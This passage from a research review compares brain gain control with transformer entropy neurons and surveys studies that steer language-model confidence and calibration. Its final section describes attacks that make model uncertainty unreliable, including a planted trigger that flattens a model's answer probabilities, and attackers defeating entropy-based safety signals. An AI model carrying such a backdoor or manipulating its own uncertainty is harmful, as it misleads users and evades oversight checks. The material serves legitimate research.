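The missing benefit came from the error signals used in training. Besides changing the activity, LayerNorm rescales these signals, subtracts their average and makes them less correlated with the activity. When Eyono and colleagues applied the same changes to the error signals in their inhibitory networks, performance recovered, and subtracting the average alone was enough.

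That last result may depend on the task, because a change in brightness adds the same amount to every pixel. RMSNorm does not subtract the average from either activity or error signals, yet it performed about as well as LayerNorm in Zhang and Sennrich's tests. Even so, normalization can affect two networks differently when their normalized activity is very similar.

### How far the likeness goes

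The two mechanisms use very similar algorithms. A cortical neuron can weaken its neighbours' responses by adding to their shared denominator, much as an entropy neuron weakens the logits. Both kinds of neuron can therefore turn down a whole set of responses without favouring any one of them.

Brains and transformers implement gain control very differently. Eyono and colleagues cite evidence that one class of inhibitory neuron in mouse visual cortex has a largely divisive and partly additive effect, and that inhibitory cells in the fruit fly's smell system scale its responses to odours. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* models the process as two interacting populations of neurons, one of which inhibits the other until the responses settle at their normalized values. In a transformer, engineers build the division into the architecture, the computer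 performs it in one step, and training determines only how the model uses it.

There is also little evidence that the two mechanisms share a function. Ren and colleagues list about ten proposed functions of cortical normalization, including keeping neurons sensitive, removing redundancy and helping the strongest response dominate. The list doesn't include adjusting confidence, although some entries concern how populations of neurons represent probabilities. Researchers used LayerNorm to aid training before anyone found entropy neurons. In both systems, controlling confidence may be a secondary use of normalization.

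Neuromodulators are a better match for entropy neurons in function, since according to several theories they partly control how decisively an animal acts. But they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Noisy cortical normalization | Neuromodulators | Entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the gain | Activity of nearby neurons | Small groups of cells deep in the brain | A few final-layer neurons, through the normalization scale |
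| How widely it acts | One local pool | Many brain areas, unevenly | All the logits for one token |
| How fast it changes | Mostly slower than a glance | From under a second to minutes | Afresh at every token |
| What reads it out | Possibly other areas that compare neurons | The neurons that the chemical reaches | Softmax |
| Is it noisy? | Yes, in the denominator | Yes | No, apart from tiny rounding differences |

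### Why a larger denominator has opposite effects

In the model by Hénaff and colleagues, a larger denominator goes with less uncertainty, but an entropy neuron that enlarges the denominator makes a transformer's output more uncertain. Part of this apparent contradiction comes from what enlarges the denominator in each case.

In the cortical experiments, a clearer stimulus drove the pool harder. Stronger evidence can likewise increase a transformer's normalization scale. In the three-coordinate example, where the unembedding ignores the third coordinate, a final state of (3, 1, 4) has a normalization scale of 2.94 and an entropy of 0.87 nats. Doubling only the two coordinates that the unembedding uses gives (6, 2, 4), which raises the scale to 4.32 and lowers the entropy to 0.75 nats. The larger denominator goes with a more confident prediction here because the extra length comes from evidence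 about the next token.

The two mechanisms still have opposite effects on uncertainty when the extra activity is irrelevant to the answer. In a transformer, irrelevant activity lowers the gain and flattens the prediction. In the model by Hénaff and colleagues, such activity in the pool would reduce gain variability, so a brain area that used gain variability to estimate uncertainty would produce a lower estimate.

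### Differences in reach and timing

A neuromodulator can change the way many brain areas respond, for seconds or minutes, and can also change what they learn. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, review the effects of neuromodulators at scales from single synapses to whole networks. They also emphasize that several neuromodulators can contribute to the same task. This makes it unlikely that any one of them is a simple confidence control.

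Cortical normalization covers a smaller area but also extends over time. Hénaff and colleagues point out that the normalization signal sums recent as well as nearby activity, so it changes slowly when the stimulus is steady.

An entropy neuron in the final layer directly affects only the prediction for the current token. Attention heads processing later tokens never receive its output, because they read from earlier points in the network. The neuron can influence later text only by changing which token the model picks. If the model always picks the top token and the neuron changes only the gain, the text is the same with or without it.

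Even a uniform, brain-wide rise in gain would have no close equivalent in a transformer's final state, because normalization would cancel it. In the cortical formula, the effect of such a rise depends on the strength of the input. When σ is 0.1, doubling drives of 0.01 and 0.02 multiplies the total response by 3.5, while doubling drives of 0.1 and 0.2 raises it by only 14%. A neuromodulator that acts before normalization would therefore mostly amplify weak signals.

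### Which brain theory fits best

Of the main theories, Doya's idea that noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature of choice, β, most closely matches entropy neurons. β multiplies the values of all available actions before a softmax, just as a transformer's gain multiplies the scores of all available tokens. An entropy neuron that doubles the scale has nearly the same effect as halving β. This ranking is an inference from the formulas and the ablation results, and there is a reasonable case against it.

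Anything that scales the inputs to a softmax acts as an inverse temperature, so we learn little about entropy neurons from their resemblance to the brain's gain control, beyond the fact that they change the scale.

Low gain also serves different purposes in the two systems. An animal may lower β to explore, trying another option because it might learn something, even when it knows which one is best. A language model's softmax produces a prediction, and training penalizes it for being more or less confident than the evidence warrants, so low gain reflects uncertainty about the next token. More noradrenaline should raise β, whereas more activity in a typical entropy neuron lowers the gain.

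The theory of population codes from Ma and colleagues also fits entropy neurons well. In this theory, the logarithm of each stimulus's probability is a weighted sum of spike counts, plus terms that are the same for every stimulus. A logit is likewise a weighted sum of the entries in the normalized final state, and raising the gain sharpens both distributions in the same way. But in a population code, higher gain means that the neurons have collected more evidence. An entropy neuron acts after the model has finished processing the text, so lowering the gain can't remove evidence and can only reduce that evidence's effect on the prediction. This is closer to a control setting, so Doya's theory seems to fit slightly better.

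Precision weighting is less similar to what entropy neurons do. It weights each source of evidence separately and balances the evidence against what the observer already expected, while entropy neurons scale everything together. LayerNorm's offset makes the two partly alike, because lower gain increases the offset's relative influence, much as an observer relies more on expectations when the evidence is poor. But entropy neurons don't need the offset, since those in LLaMA2 work without one.

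Yu and Dayan's theory links noradrenaline to unexpected change. The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is especially active when text repeats itself, which is when the model predicts well, so its activity fits poorly with a signal of unexpected change.

Of the brain's mechanisms, gain variability fits the transformer worst. If a researcher gives a transformer the same text twice, the normalization scale is the same both times. The scale also doesn't vary across units at a single moment, because every entry of the final state is divided by the same number. Measuring gain variability across repeats or across units would therefore give zero, however uncertain the model was.

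Hénaff and colleagues draw a different parallel with machine learning, comparing their coding scheme to methods that replace slow, exact inference with a single-pass approximation.

### Artificial networks with brain-inspired gain

Some researchers have added brain-inspired gain to artificial networks. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) used it to address the "stability gap", a temporary drop in performance on old tasks when a network starts learning a new one. The drop occurs even if the network continues to train on the old data.

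They gave each neuron a gain that multiplies its incoming weights. Surprise raises the gain, which then decays towards its baseline:

next gain = γ × gain + (1 − γ) × baseline + η × surprise

Here γ sets how slowly the gain decays, and η sets how strongly it reacts to the surprise signal. That signal depends on how much a change in gain would affect the network's error. If the baseline is 1, γ is 0.9 and a burst raises the gain to 1.5, the gain decays to about 1.17 after ten steps.

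Higher gain speeds up learning because it enlarges each update to the underlying weights and then multiplies the updated weights when the network uses them. The effective update therefore grows with the square of the gain. At a gain of 1.5, it is 2.25 times its usual size, and ten steps later it has fallen to about 1.4 times. The network can therefore adapt quickly after a change and then stabilize.

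On several image-recognition benchmarks, this method reduced the stability gap more than three standard training methods did, while keeping competitive accuracy. This result is good evidence that temporary, surprise-driven gain can help learning. The method closely follows the work of Wainstein and colleagues, except that their networks changed gain only after training had finished.

But this mechanism is almost the reverse of an entropy neuron. Gain rises when the network makes unexpected errors, and this helps mainly by changing what the network learns. An entropy neuron lowers the gain on a prediction while the weights stay fixed. In a simple network without normalization, higher gain would also tend to enlarge the logits, making predictions more confident just after a surprise. The benchmarks tested forgetting and accuracy, so they don't show whether this happens or whether it harms calibration.

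In a related case study by Mei and colleagues, mechanisms inspired by dopamine and noradrenaline improved an artificial network's performance on a Go/No-Go task, where the learner has to respond to some signals and withhold a response to others. This is further evidence that neuromodulation can inspire useful designs, but not that ordinary transformers already contain something similar.

### The case for local precision

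A single gain for the whole output cannot reduce an unreliable source's influence relative to a reliable one's. Suppose an unreliable source contributes 3 to the logit for one answer, and a reliable source contributes 2 to the logit for another. Halving the gain changes these to 1.5 and 1, so the unreliable source's answer still has the higher logit. Weighting only the unreliable source by 0.2 reduces its contribution to 0.6 and leaves the other at 2, so the reliable source's answer now has the higher logit.

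In *A Cellular Doctrine of Morality*, Adeel (2026) argues for mechanisms of the second kind, based on pyramidal neurons in the cortex. These cells receive sensory evidence at one site and contextual input at another, and fire a rapid burst when both arrive together. Adeel interprets this as a way of checking whether evidence fits its context before passing it on, "rather than relying on higher-level gain control". According to Adeel, transformers lack such a check, so they process unreliable information through many layers before anything suppresses it.

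The objection to global gain is valid but incomplete. Entropy neurons act after the transformer has combined its evidence, and can only lower its confidence in the result. Chalk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the brain using a model in which each input has its own divisor.

Adeel's criticism of transformers is less convincing. Attention heads already weight information according to its content and context, and training could teach them to give less weight to unreliable sources. Whether they do this well enough has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the architecture alone. Agreement with context is also an imperfect test of truth, as Adeel acknowledges, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other. The two approaches could also be combined, with local weights determining the answer and a global gain adjusting confidence in it.

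### How to test for a shared mechanism

The formulas show that brains and transformers can use similar calculations. To show that they control confidence through the same mechanism, researchers would need to change the denominator directly in both and see whether confidence changes in the same way.

In an animal, this could start with a monkey judging whether stripes tilt slightly left or right of vertical. After each judgment, the monkey could bet on its answer or take a smaller, certain reward. The experimenters would artificially stimulate neurons that prefer horizontal stripes. These neurons favour neither answer, but they should add to the denominator that divides the responses of the neurons that do. If the brain has something like an entropy neuron, the monkey should bet less often while choosing left and right in the same proportions. If the brain instead estimates uncertainty from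 gain variability, the larger denominator should make the monkey bet more often.

The cortical formula also predicts how much the responses should change. Suppose the stimulation adds 0.1 to the denominator and σ is 0.1. If the pool's summed squared drive is 0.05, responses should fall to 38% of their previous level. If it is 0.5, they should fall only to 84%. An effect that subtracted the same number of spikes in both cases would point to a different mechanism.

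Stimulation could also affect confidence in another way, such as by distracting the animal. Stolfo and colleagues addressed the equivalent problem in language models by holding the normalization scale fixed. In the monkey, experimenters could continue the stimulation and use a second intervention to restore the other neurons' normal firing. If the monkey's betting also returned to normal, the effect must have depended on those neurons' gain.

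Even then, the experiment would show only that the mechanism can regulate confidence, not that either system uses it when it should. In language models, researchers have yet to test whether an entropy neuron is more active on wrong predictions than on right ones when the model would be equally confident without the neuron. In the monkey, they could record the neurons that supply the denominator and test whether their activity predicts errors among trials with the same stimulus. The language-model test needs no new technology, and a negative result would undermine the comparison before anyone had to attempt the much harder animal experiment.

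## Steering experiments that try to make model uncertainty more reliable

Researchers have tried to correct language models' confidence by rescaling their output and by steering (changing a model's internal activations while it runs). Most steering experiments change something other than gain. Knowing how much a change in gain alone could correct confidence helps in judging these experiments.

### What a change in gain can repair

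Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions with a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, and gets 70 right. A temperature of about 2.6 lowers its confidence to 0.7, which matches its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.2 to zero.

Suppose the model answers 90% of one half of the questions correctly and 50% of the other half. After the correction, every answer still has the same confidence, 0.7, so a user can't tell which to check. A fixed temperature can't separate the two halves, because the model originally gave them the same confidence. The gain would have to stay at 1 for the easier questions and fall almost to zero for the harder ones, which requires a signal that distinguishes them.

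ECE doesn't detect this failure, but two other measures do. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

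| Correction | Confidence, easier half | Confidence, harder half | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Temperature of 2.6 for all | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Gain that varies with the question | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Even when gain is set using good information, it can't lower confidence in the top answer below 0.5 with two options or 0.25 with four, because low gain only pushes the options towards equal probability. If a model is right on only 30% of some two-option questions, perhaps because they concern popular misconceptions, it would do better to switch its answer, but no positive gain can change which option ranks first.

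### Fixed and learned temperatures

The fixed temperature that Guo and colleagues tested on image classifiers in 2017 is still a standard correction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), using a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The best temperature was 4.1, which would lower a probability of 99% to 75% if the only other answer had 1%, so GPT-4o had been very overconfident. After the correction, its ECE was 0.046.

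GPT-4o also had an AUROC of 0.90, so its confidence already separated right answers from wrong ones well and mainly needed rescaling. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, had an AUROC of only 0.62. Temperature scaling could make its average confidence match its accuracy, but its confidence would remain a poor guide to whether individual answers were right.

Kumaran and colleagues note that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged. This is true with two options, but with four, a fixed temperature can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has logits of 0, −0.1, −12 and −12, and another has logits of 0, −1.5, −1.5 and −1.5. At a temperature of 1, the model is more confident on the second (0.60 against 0.52). At a temperature of 4, it is more confident on the first (0.48 against 0.33), because that question's two least likely options still get very little probability.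 Any resulting change in AUROC comes from the shapes of the distributions, since the temperature contains no information about the question.

Temperatures that depend on the input are an older idea. *Contextual Temperature for Language Modeling* (Wang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) trained a recurrent language model to set a temperature from the preceding words. The model had lower perplexity than one of the same size without learned temperatures: 53.2 versus 56.4 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, and 60.1 versus 61.3 on WikiText-2, taken from Wikipedia. The average temperature was highest at the start of a sentence, where the model had the least context, and fell as the sentence went on.

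Each word in the vocabulary had its own temperature, so this was not a global gain. If two words have logits of 2 and 1.5 and temperatures of 4 and 2, their scaled logits are 0.5 and 0.75, and the second word becomes the more likely one. Wang and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text, not its calibration, so their results support letting temperature vary but don't show that doing so made the model's confidence more reliable.

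### Correcting token probabilities from inside the model

A newer method looks for the missing information about each question in the model's activations. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the error in the probability a model gives each option of a multiple-choice question, using the model's activations for that option. The error is 1 − p for a correct option with probability p, and −p for a wrong one. The method then adds each predicted error to that option's probability.

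Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the network predicts errors of −0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. The corrected probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The second option now ranks first, a change that a gain could not make. Miao and colleagues call this method steering, but it corrects the model's output and leaves its activations unchanged.

In three models with 7 billion parameters, CORAL raised accuracy by 10% and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 50% on average. On four tests not used in training, the figures were 14% and 49%. Some of the reduction in ECE could come from the higher accuracy. If a model's average confidence stays at 0.7 while its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the gap between them halves even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The method also needed between 8,400 and 10,000 labelled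 training questions, many more than it takes to fit one temperature.

Steering activations directly has been less effective for token probabilities. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, reasoned that a model should be less confident when a question has several readings. They computed "ambiguity directions" by subtracting a model's average activations for clear sentences from its average activations for ambiguous versions of the same sentences, then added these directions to the model's activations as it answered.

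They also developed a fine-tuning method, DART, which trains a model on questions and answers while penalizing changes to its activations that lie outside the ambiguity directions. The penalty is stronger on questions where the model already gives the right answer a high probability. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have more than one reading. Smooth ECE is a version of ECE that doesn't depend on how researchers sort predictions into bins, and F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

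| Method | Smooth ECE (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering towards ambiguity | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Steering improved calibration slightly but made the answers worse. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved about nine-tenths of DART's improvement in calibration, so the ambiguity directions contributed to that improvement but were not its main cause. Nikas and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods on multiple-choice questions, where temperature scaling and three other output corrections also reduced calibration error substantially. Combining these corrections with fine-tuning often reduced it further.

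Changing a model's entropy is much easier than making its uncertainty more reliable. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, followed the path that a model's middle-layer activations take from one token to the next. Shifting the activations slightly along this path changed next-token entropy more consistently than shifting them in other directions. Entropy can therefore be raised or lowered well before the final normalization, but King et al. did not test whether doing so improved calibration.

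None of these studies tried to improve calibration by adjusting entropy neurons or the normalization scale. A fixed adjustment probably wouldn't beat temperature scaling, since both multiply all the logits by the same number (almost exactly, in models with LayerNorm). An adjustment that varied with the question could do better if a signal inside the model predicted the model's errors. Researchers could test this by using the same signal to set the activity of the entropy neurons in one experiment and an ordinary temperature in another. If both improved calibration equally, the improvement would be due to the signal, and the neurons would be just another way to apply it.

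### Steering a model to answer or abstain

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the four-option SimpleQA questions and added a fifth option to abstain. They warned the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

To build a steering vector, they chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They averaged its activations at the end of the prompt for each group and took the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted this vector, scaled to at most 6% of the residual stream's usual norm, while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

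Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over the layers where steering worked best. As coverage, the share of questions it answered, rose from 33.5% to 93% between these two extremes, accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

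These figures imply that Gemma answered about 20% of all questions correctly and 14% incorrectly at the most cautious setting, compared with 50% and 43% at the most confident. The additional answers were right about half the time, so Gemma was only slightly more accurate on the questions it still answered when cautious than on the ones it skipped. Steering strongly affected how often Gemma answered, but did little to limit its answers to questions it would get right.

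A gain on the final logits could not have produced this result, because Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, and abstaining was one of the options. The steering instead moved probability between abstaining and the real answers.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the result as causal evidence that confidence drives abstention. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect. But Gemma abstains exactly when the abstention option has the highest probability, so a shift in those probabilities is very close to the decision itself. They also built the vector from Gemma's tendency to answer rather than abstain, so it may partly represent that tendency instead of confidence. A vector built from questions with no option to abstain would better test whether confidence is the cause.

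Even a well-calibrated model may not act on its confidence as a user expects. In another part of the study, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. According to the abstention model they fitted to its choices, GPT-4o would abstain half the time at 80% confidence even when the threshold was 46%. Correcting its probabilities would not remove this extra caution, because the caution comes from how GPT-4o uses them.

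### Steering the confidence a model states

Chatbot users usually see a model's confidence as stated in its answer, in words or numbers, not its token probabilities. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tried to correct this verbalized confidence in two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The questions came from PopQA (facts about people, places and works), NQOpen (questions from Google searches) and the multiple-choice test MMLU.

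The researchers first looked for the parts of each model that inflate its ratings. They took questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly and replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one, which often made the model prefer lower ratings. They identified the ten components that contributed most to this change, mostly blocks of neurons in the middle and later layers. To steer the model, they subtracted the average difference in those components' output, multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The table shows ECE at several strengths.

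| Model and questions | No steering | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.170 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.217 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.201 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.338 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.074 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.318 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

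Moderate steering greatly reduced ECE, especially on the open-ended questions. Stronger steering raised it again in most cases, although Llama's ECE on MMLU was still falling at a strength of 0.8. The method also worked in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where a strength of 0.6 cut ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

At high strengths, the steering probably went wrong by pushing most of Qwen's confidence ratings close to zero. At 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score on PopQA were both 0.170. The two scores are equal when a model's confidence ratings are all zero, because both then equal its accuracy.

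Llama's best ECE on PopQA also came with a worse Brier score. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered its ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Its ratings became less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though they matched its accuracy better on average. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% can't make this distinction at all, yet it has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16.

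In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, steering did worse than Platt scaling, a simpler correction that converts each stated confidence to log-odds, multiplies it by one fitted number and adds another. In four comparisons, Platt scaling gave ECEs between 0.008 and 0.036, while the best steering gave ECEs between 0.020 and 0.103. The steering results also slightly overstate how well steering works, because the researchers chose the best steering strength on the same questions they used to report the results. They say they aimed to test the mechanism, not to outperform existing methods.

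Temperature scaling did worse than the best steering on the open-ended questions, leaving ECEs between 0.245 and 0.304, probably because of the floor described earlier. It can pull a single confidence rating towards 50% but never past it, so if a model is right on only 20% of questions, a gap of at least 30 points remains between its confidence and its accuracy. Platt scaling can move ratings past 50% because it also adds a constant.

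A control experiment on Qwen shows a limit of this steering. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the correct one lowered its preference for high ratings by 8.5 logits, and replacing it with another plausible wrong answer lowered that preference by 7.7. The components therefore respond to whether Qwen gave the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is correct. Subtracting their average contribution removes a general bias, much as a fixed correction to the output would, but it can't add information about which answers are wrong.

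Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used a prediction of the model's accuracy to choose how strongly to steer it on each question. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict from the question alone how often the model would answer correctly. They also measured how much different steering strengths changed the model's stated confidence. For each new question, they used the strength that should make the stated confidence match the probe's prediction.

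On MATH, a set of competition problems, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. SteerConf, which combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts, gave ECEs of 0.463, 0.243 and 0.195 on the same three models, respectively. Steering with input-dependent information can make stated confidence much better calibrated.

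The probe supplied all the information about correctness, and the steering only made the model repeat it. The comparison leaves out the simpler option of showing users the probe's prediction directly. Miao and Ungar also averaged 50 ratings for each question, so a single rating shown to a user would be less reliable.

The method collects the confidence rating in a separate run, in which the model does not solve the problem. When the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, stronger steering of the rating made its solutions less accurate. In Qwen, the direction for high stated confidence also pointed partly away from the direction for high accuracy, with a cosine similarity of −0.63 in one layer. Developers would therefore need an extra run to get a better rating without making the solutions less accurate.

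### Why a change in gain may not reach stated confidence

Token probabilities and stated confidence often disagree, and neither is always better calibrated. Nikas and colleagues found that stated confidence was far worse calibrated than token probabilities on their tests. Miao and Ungar found the opposite on MATH, where token probabilities had expected calibration errors between 0.68 and 0.75 in the three models they tested. When a model reasons step by step, as on MATH, its final answer can have a high probability even if the working was wrong.

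Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its confidence ratings. They gave the model trivia questions and its earlier answers, and asked it to choose a confidence category. They then changed its activations at different points in the text to see which changes altered the rating.

Steering worked mainly in layers 21 to 25 at the line break just after the answer, and mainly in layers 30 to 35 at the point just before Gemma wrote its rating. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence question lowered Gemma's confidence in an answer it had rated with high confidence. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, before it processes the request for a rating, and to retrieve that evaluation later.

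In a shorter prompt, the researchers also blocked attention between the two points. This changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention to a neighbouring token. The line break is clearly part of the route, but the modest difference suggests that there are other routes.

Interventions at the token just before the answer did not change the model's stated confidence, even though the final state at that position determines the probabilities for the first word of the answer. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token probabilities, but average token probability was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

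Changing the final-layer gain need not change a model's stated confidence, because the final layer can affect later tokens only through the token the model picks. If the model always picks the most likely token, lowering the gain while it answers doesn't change the answer. The model then evaluates the same text and states the same confidence, even though the probabilities of the answer's tokens are lower.

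Lowering the gain while the model writes the rating makes sampled ratings less consistent, but doesn't systematically make them express more doubt. Suppose the model gives "95" a probability of 0.6, "90" a probability of 0.3 and "50" a probability of 0.1. Halving the gain changes these to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A model that always picks the top token still writes "95". If it samples instead, its average rating falls from 89 to about 85, but only because the flatter distribution makes low ratings more likely to be sampled. If "50" had been the most likely rating and "95" the main alternative, the same change would have raised the average.

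Different ways of expressing doubt can also respond differently to the same intervention. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories about hidden objects. If a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out only one, the model should express uncertainty about the other two. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it could use words such as "might", in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

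Mazzaccara and colleagues then found 20 internal features that promoted words such as "might", and tripled their activity on the cases that Qwen had got wrong. This removed nearly all of the 34 wording errors and turned 30 of 82 failures to abstain into "I don't know", but it lowered only one of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. Qwen had beforehand given "5" an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, which left the features little room to change the rating. The researchers boosted the features only where Qwen had been overconfident, so this test doesn't show whether doing so would also make Qwen doubtful where its confidence was justified.

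### How much hidden states add to the output

An input-dependent gain requires a signal of how likely the model is to be wrong, and the model's hidden states (its internal activations) are the obvious source. The final hidden state determines the output probabilities, so the hidden states contain at least as much information as the output. Researchers disagree about how much more they contain and whether a probe can extract it.

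In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations held little information about whether its answers would be right beyond what its token probabilities already gave. A probe of the activations just before Gemma answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for Gemma's calibrated token probabilities. The same activations predicted Gemma's stated confidence and its token probabilities much better than they predicted correctness. For these questions, a gain based on the probe would have used no better information than was already in the output it was meant to correct.

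Other studies suggest that activations contain information that the output doesn't use. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. Scoring new answers along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probability. Token probability is a fairly weak baseline, because it also depends on how common an answer's wording is. CORAL's gains in accuracy also suggest that activations contain unused information, although a network trained on thousands of questions may have learned part of the task itself.

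*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The study tested probes in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 and clearly outperformed measures based on the output. On standard factual questions, the probes and the output-based measures performed about equally well. A model that has read a false claim many times may give it a high probability even if its activations distinguish the claim from the truth. When a model lacks a fact, its activations may contain no more useful information than its output.

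The researchers supplied the answers that the probes classified, so the probes' high scores may not carry over to answers a model writes itself. The probes also transferred poorly between question sets. A probe trained on one set had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar limit in two of their models, where the directions for school science, general knowledge and misconceptions were nearly at right angles to one another, so a direction that worked for one type of question was little use for another.

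A probe can also predict errors without necessarily detecting self-knowledge. The direction that Miao and Ungar found in Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model solved a problem over repeated attempts. It may partly reflect how difficult the problem looks, which another program could estimate from the question alone. The direction would still be useful for setting the gain, but it would be weaker evidence that the model has privileged information about its own mistakes. A fair comparison would give a probe and an output-based method the same labelled examples, include a third method that sees only the question, and test all three on a new type of question.

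Gain can help least with misconceptions, which is where hidden states seem to add the most information. On TruthfulQA, choosing answers by token probability was right 29% to 40% of the time in the models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, while choosing them by their scores along the internal direction was right 72% to 81% of the time. A gain guided by that direction could lower the models' confidence in the misconceptions but would still leave each one ranked first.

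## Attack experiments that make model uncertainty less reliable

A change in gain can worsen a model's calibration without changing any of its answers. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. If someone multiplies its logits by 0.18, its confidence falls to 0.6, but it still gets 90 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.3, which a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not detect.

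*Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that alter a classifier's input to change its confidence but not its predicted class. Research on language models is still limited. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) mentions only "a small body of work" on prompts that make models seem too confident or too doubtful.

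False confidence leads users to accept answers they should have checked. If a company sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, false confidence lets errors skip review, and false doubt sends the reviewers more cases than they can handle. False doubt also causes a model that declines to answer when unsure to refuse questions it could have answered.

Some proposed security measures also depend on uncertainty. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) found that models were more uncertain when an attacker had tricked them into a wrong answer, which could help detect such attacks. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that four models had lower entropy when they refused harmful requests than when they complied, and proposes entropy as a safety signal. An attacker who could control a model's uncertainty might defeat both measures.

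### A planted trigger that raises uncertainty

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a backdoor can raise a language model's uncertainty without changing its chosen answer.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, everyday stories, common sense and dialogue. When a trigger was present, the training pushed the answer options towards equal probabilities while keeping the original answer the most probable. The trigger could be a short string, a slight change in the prompt's wording or a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean style.

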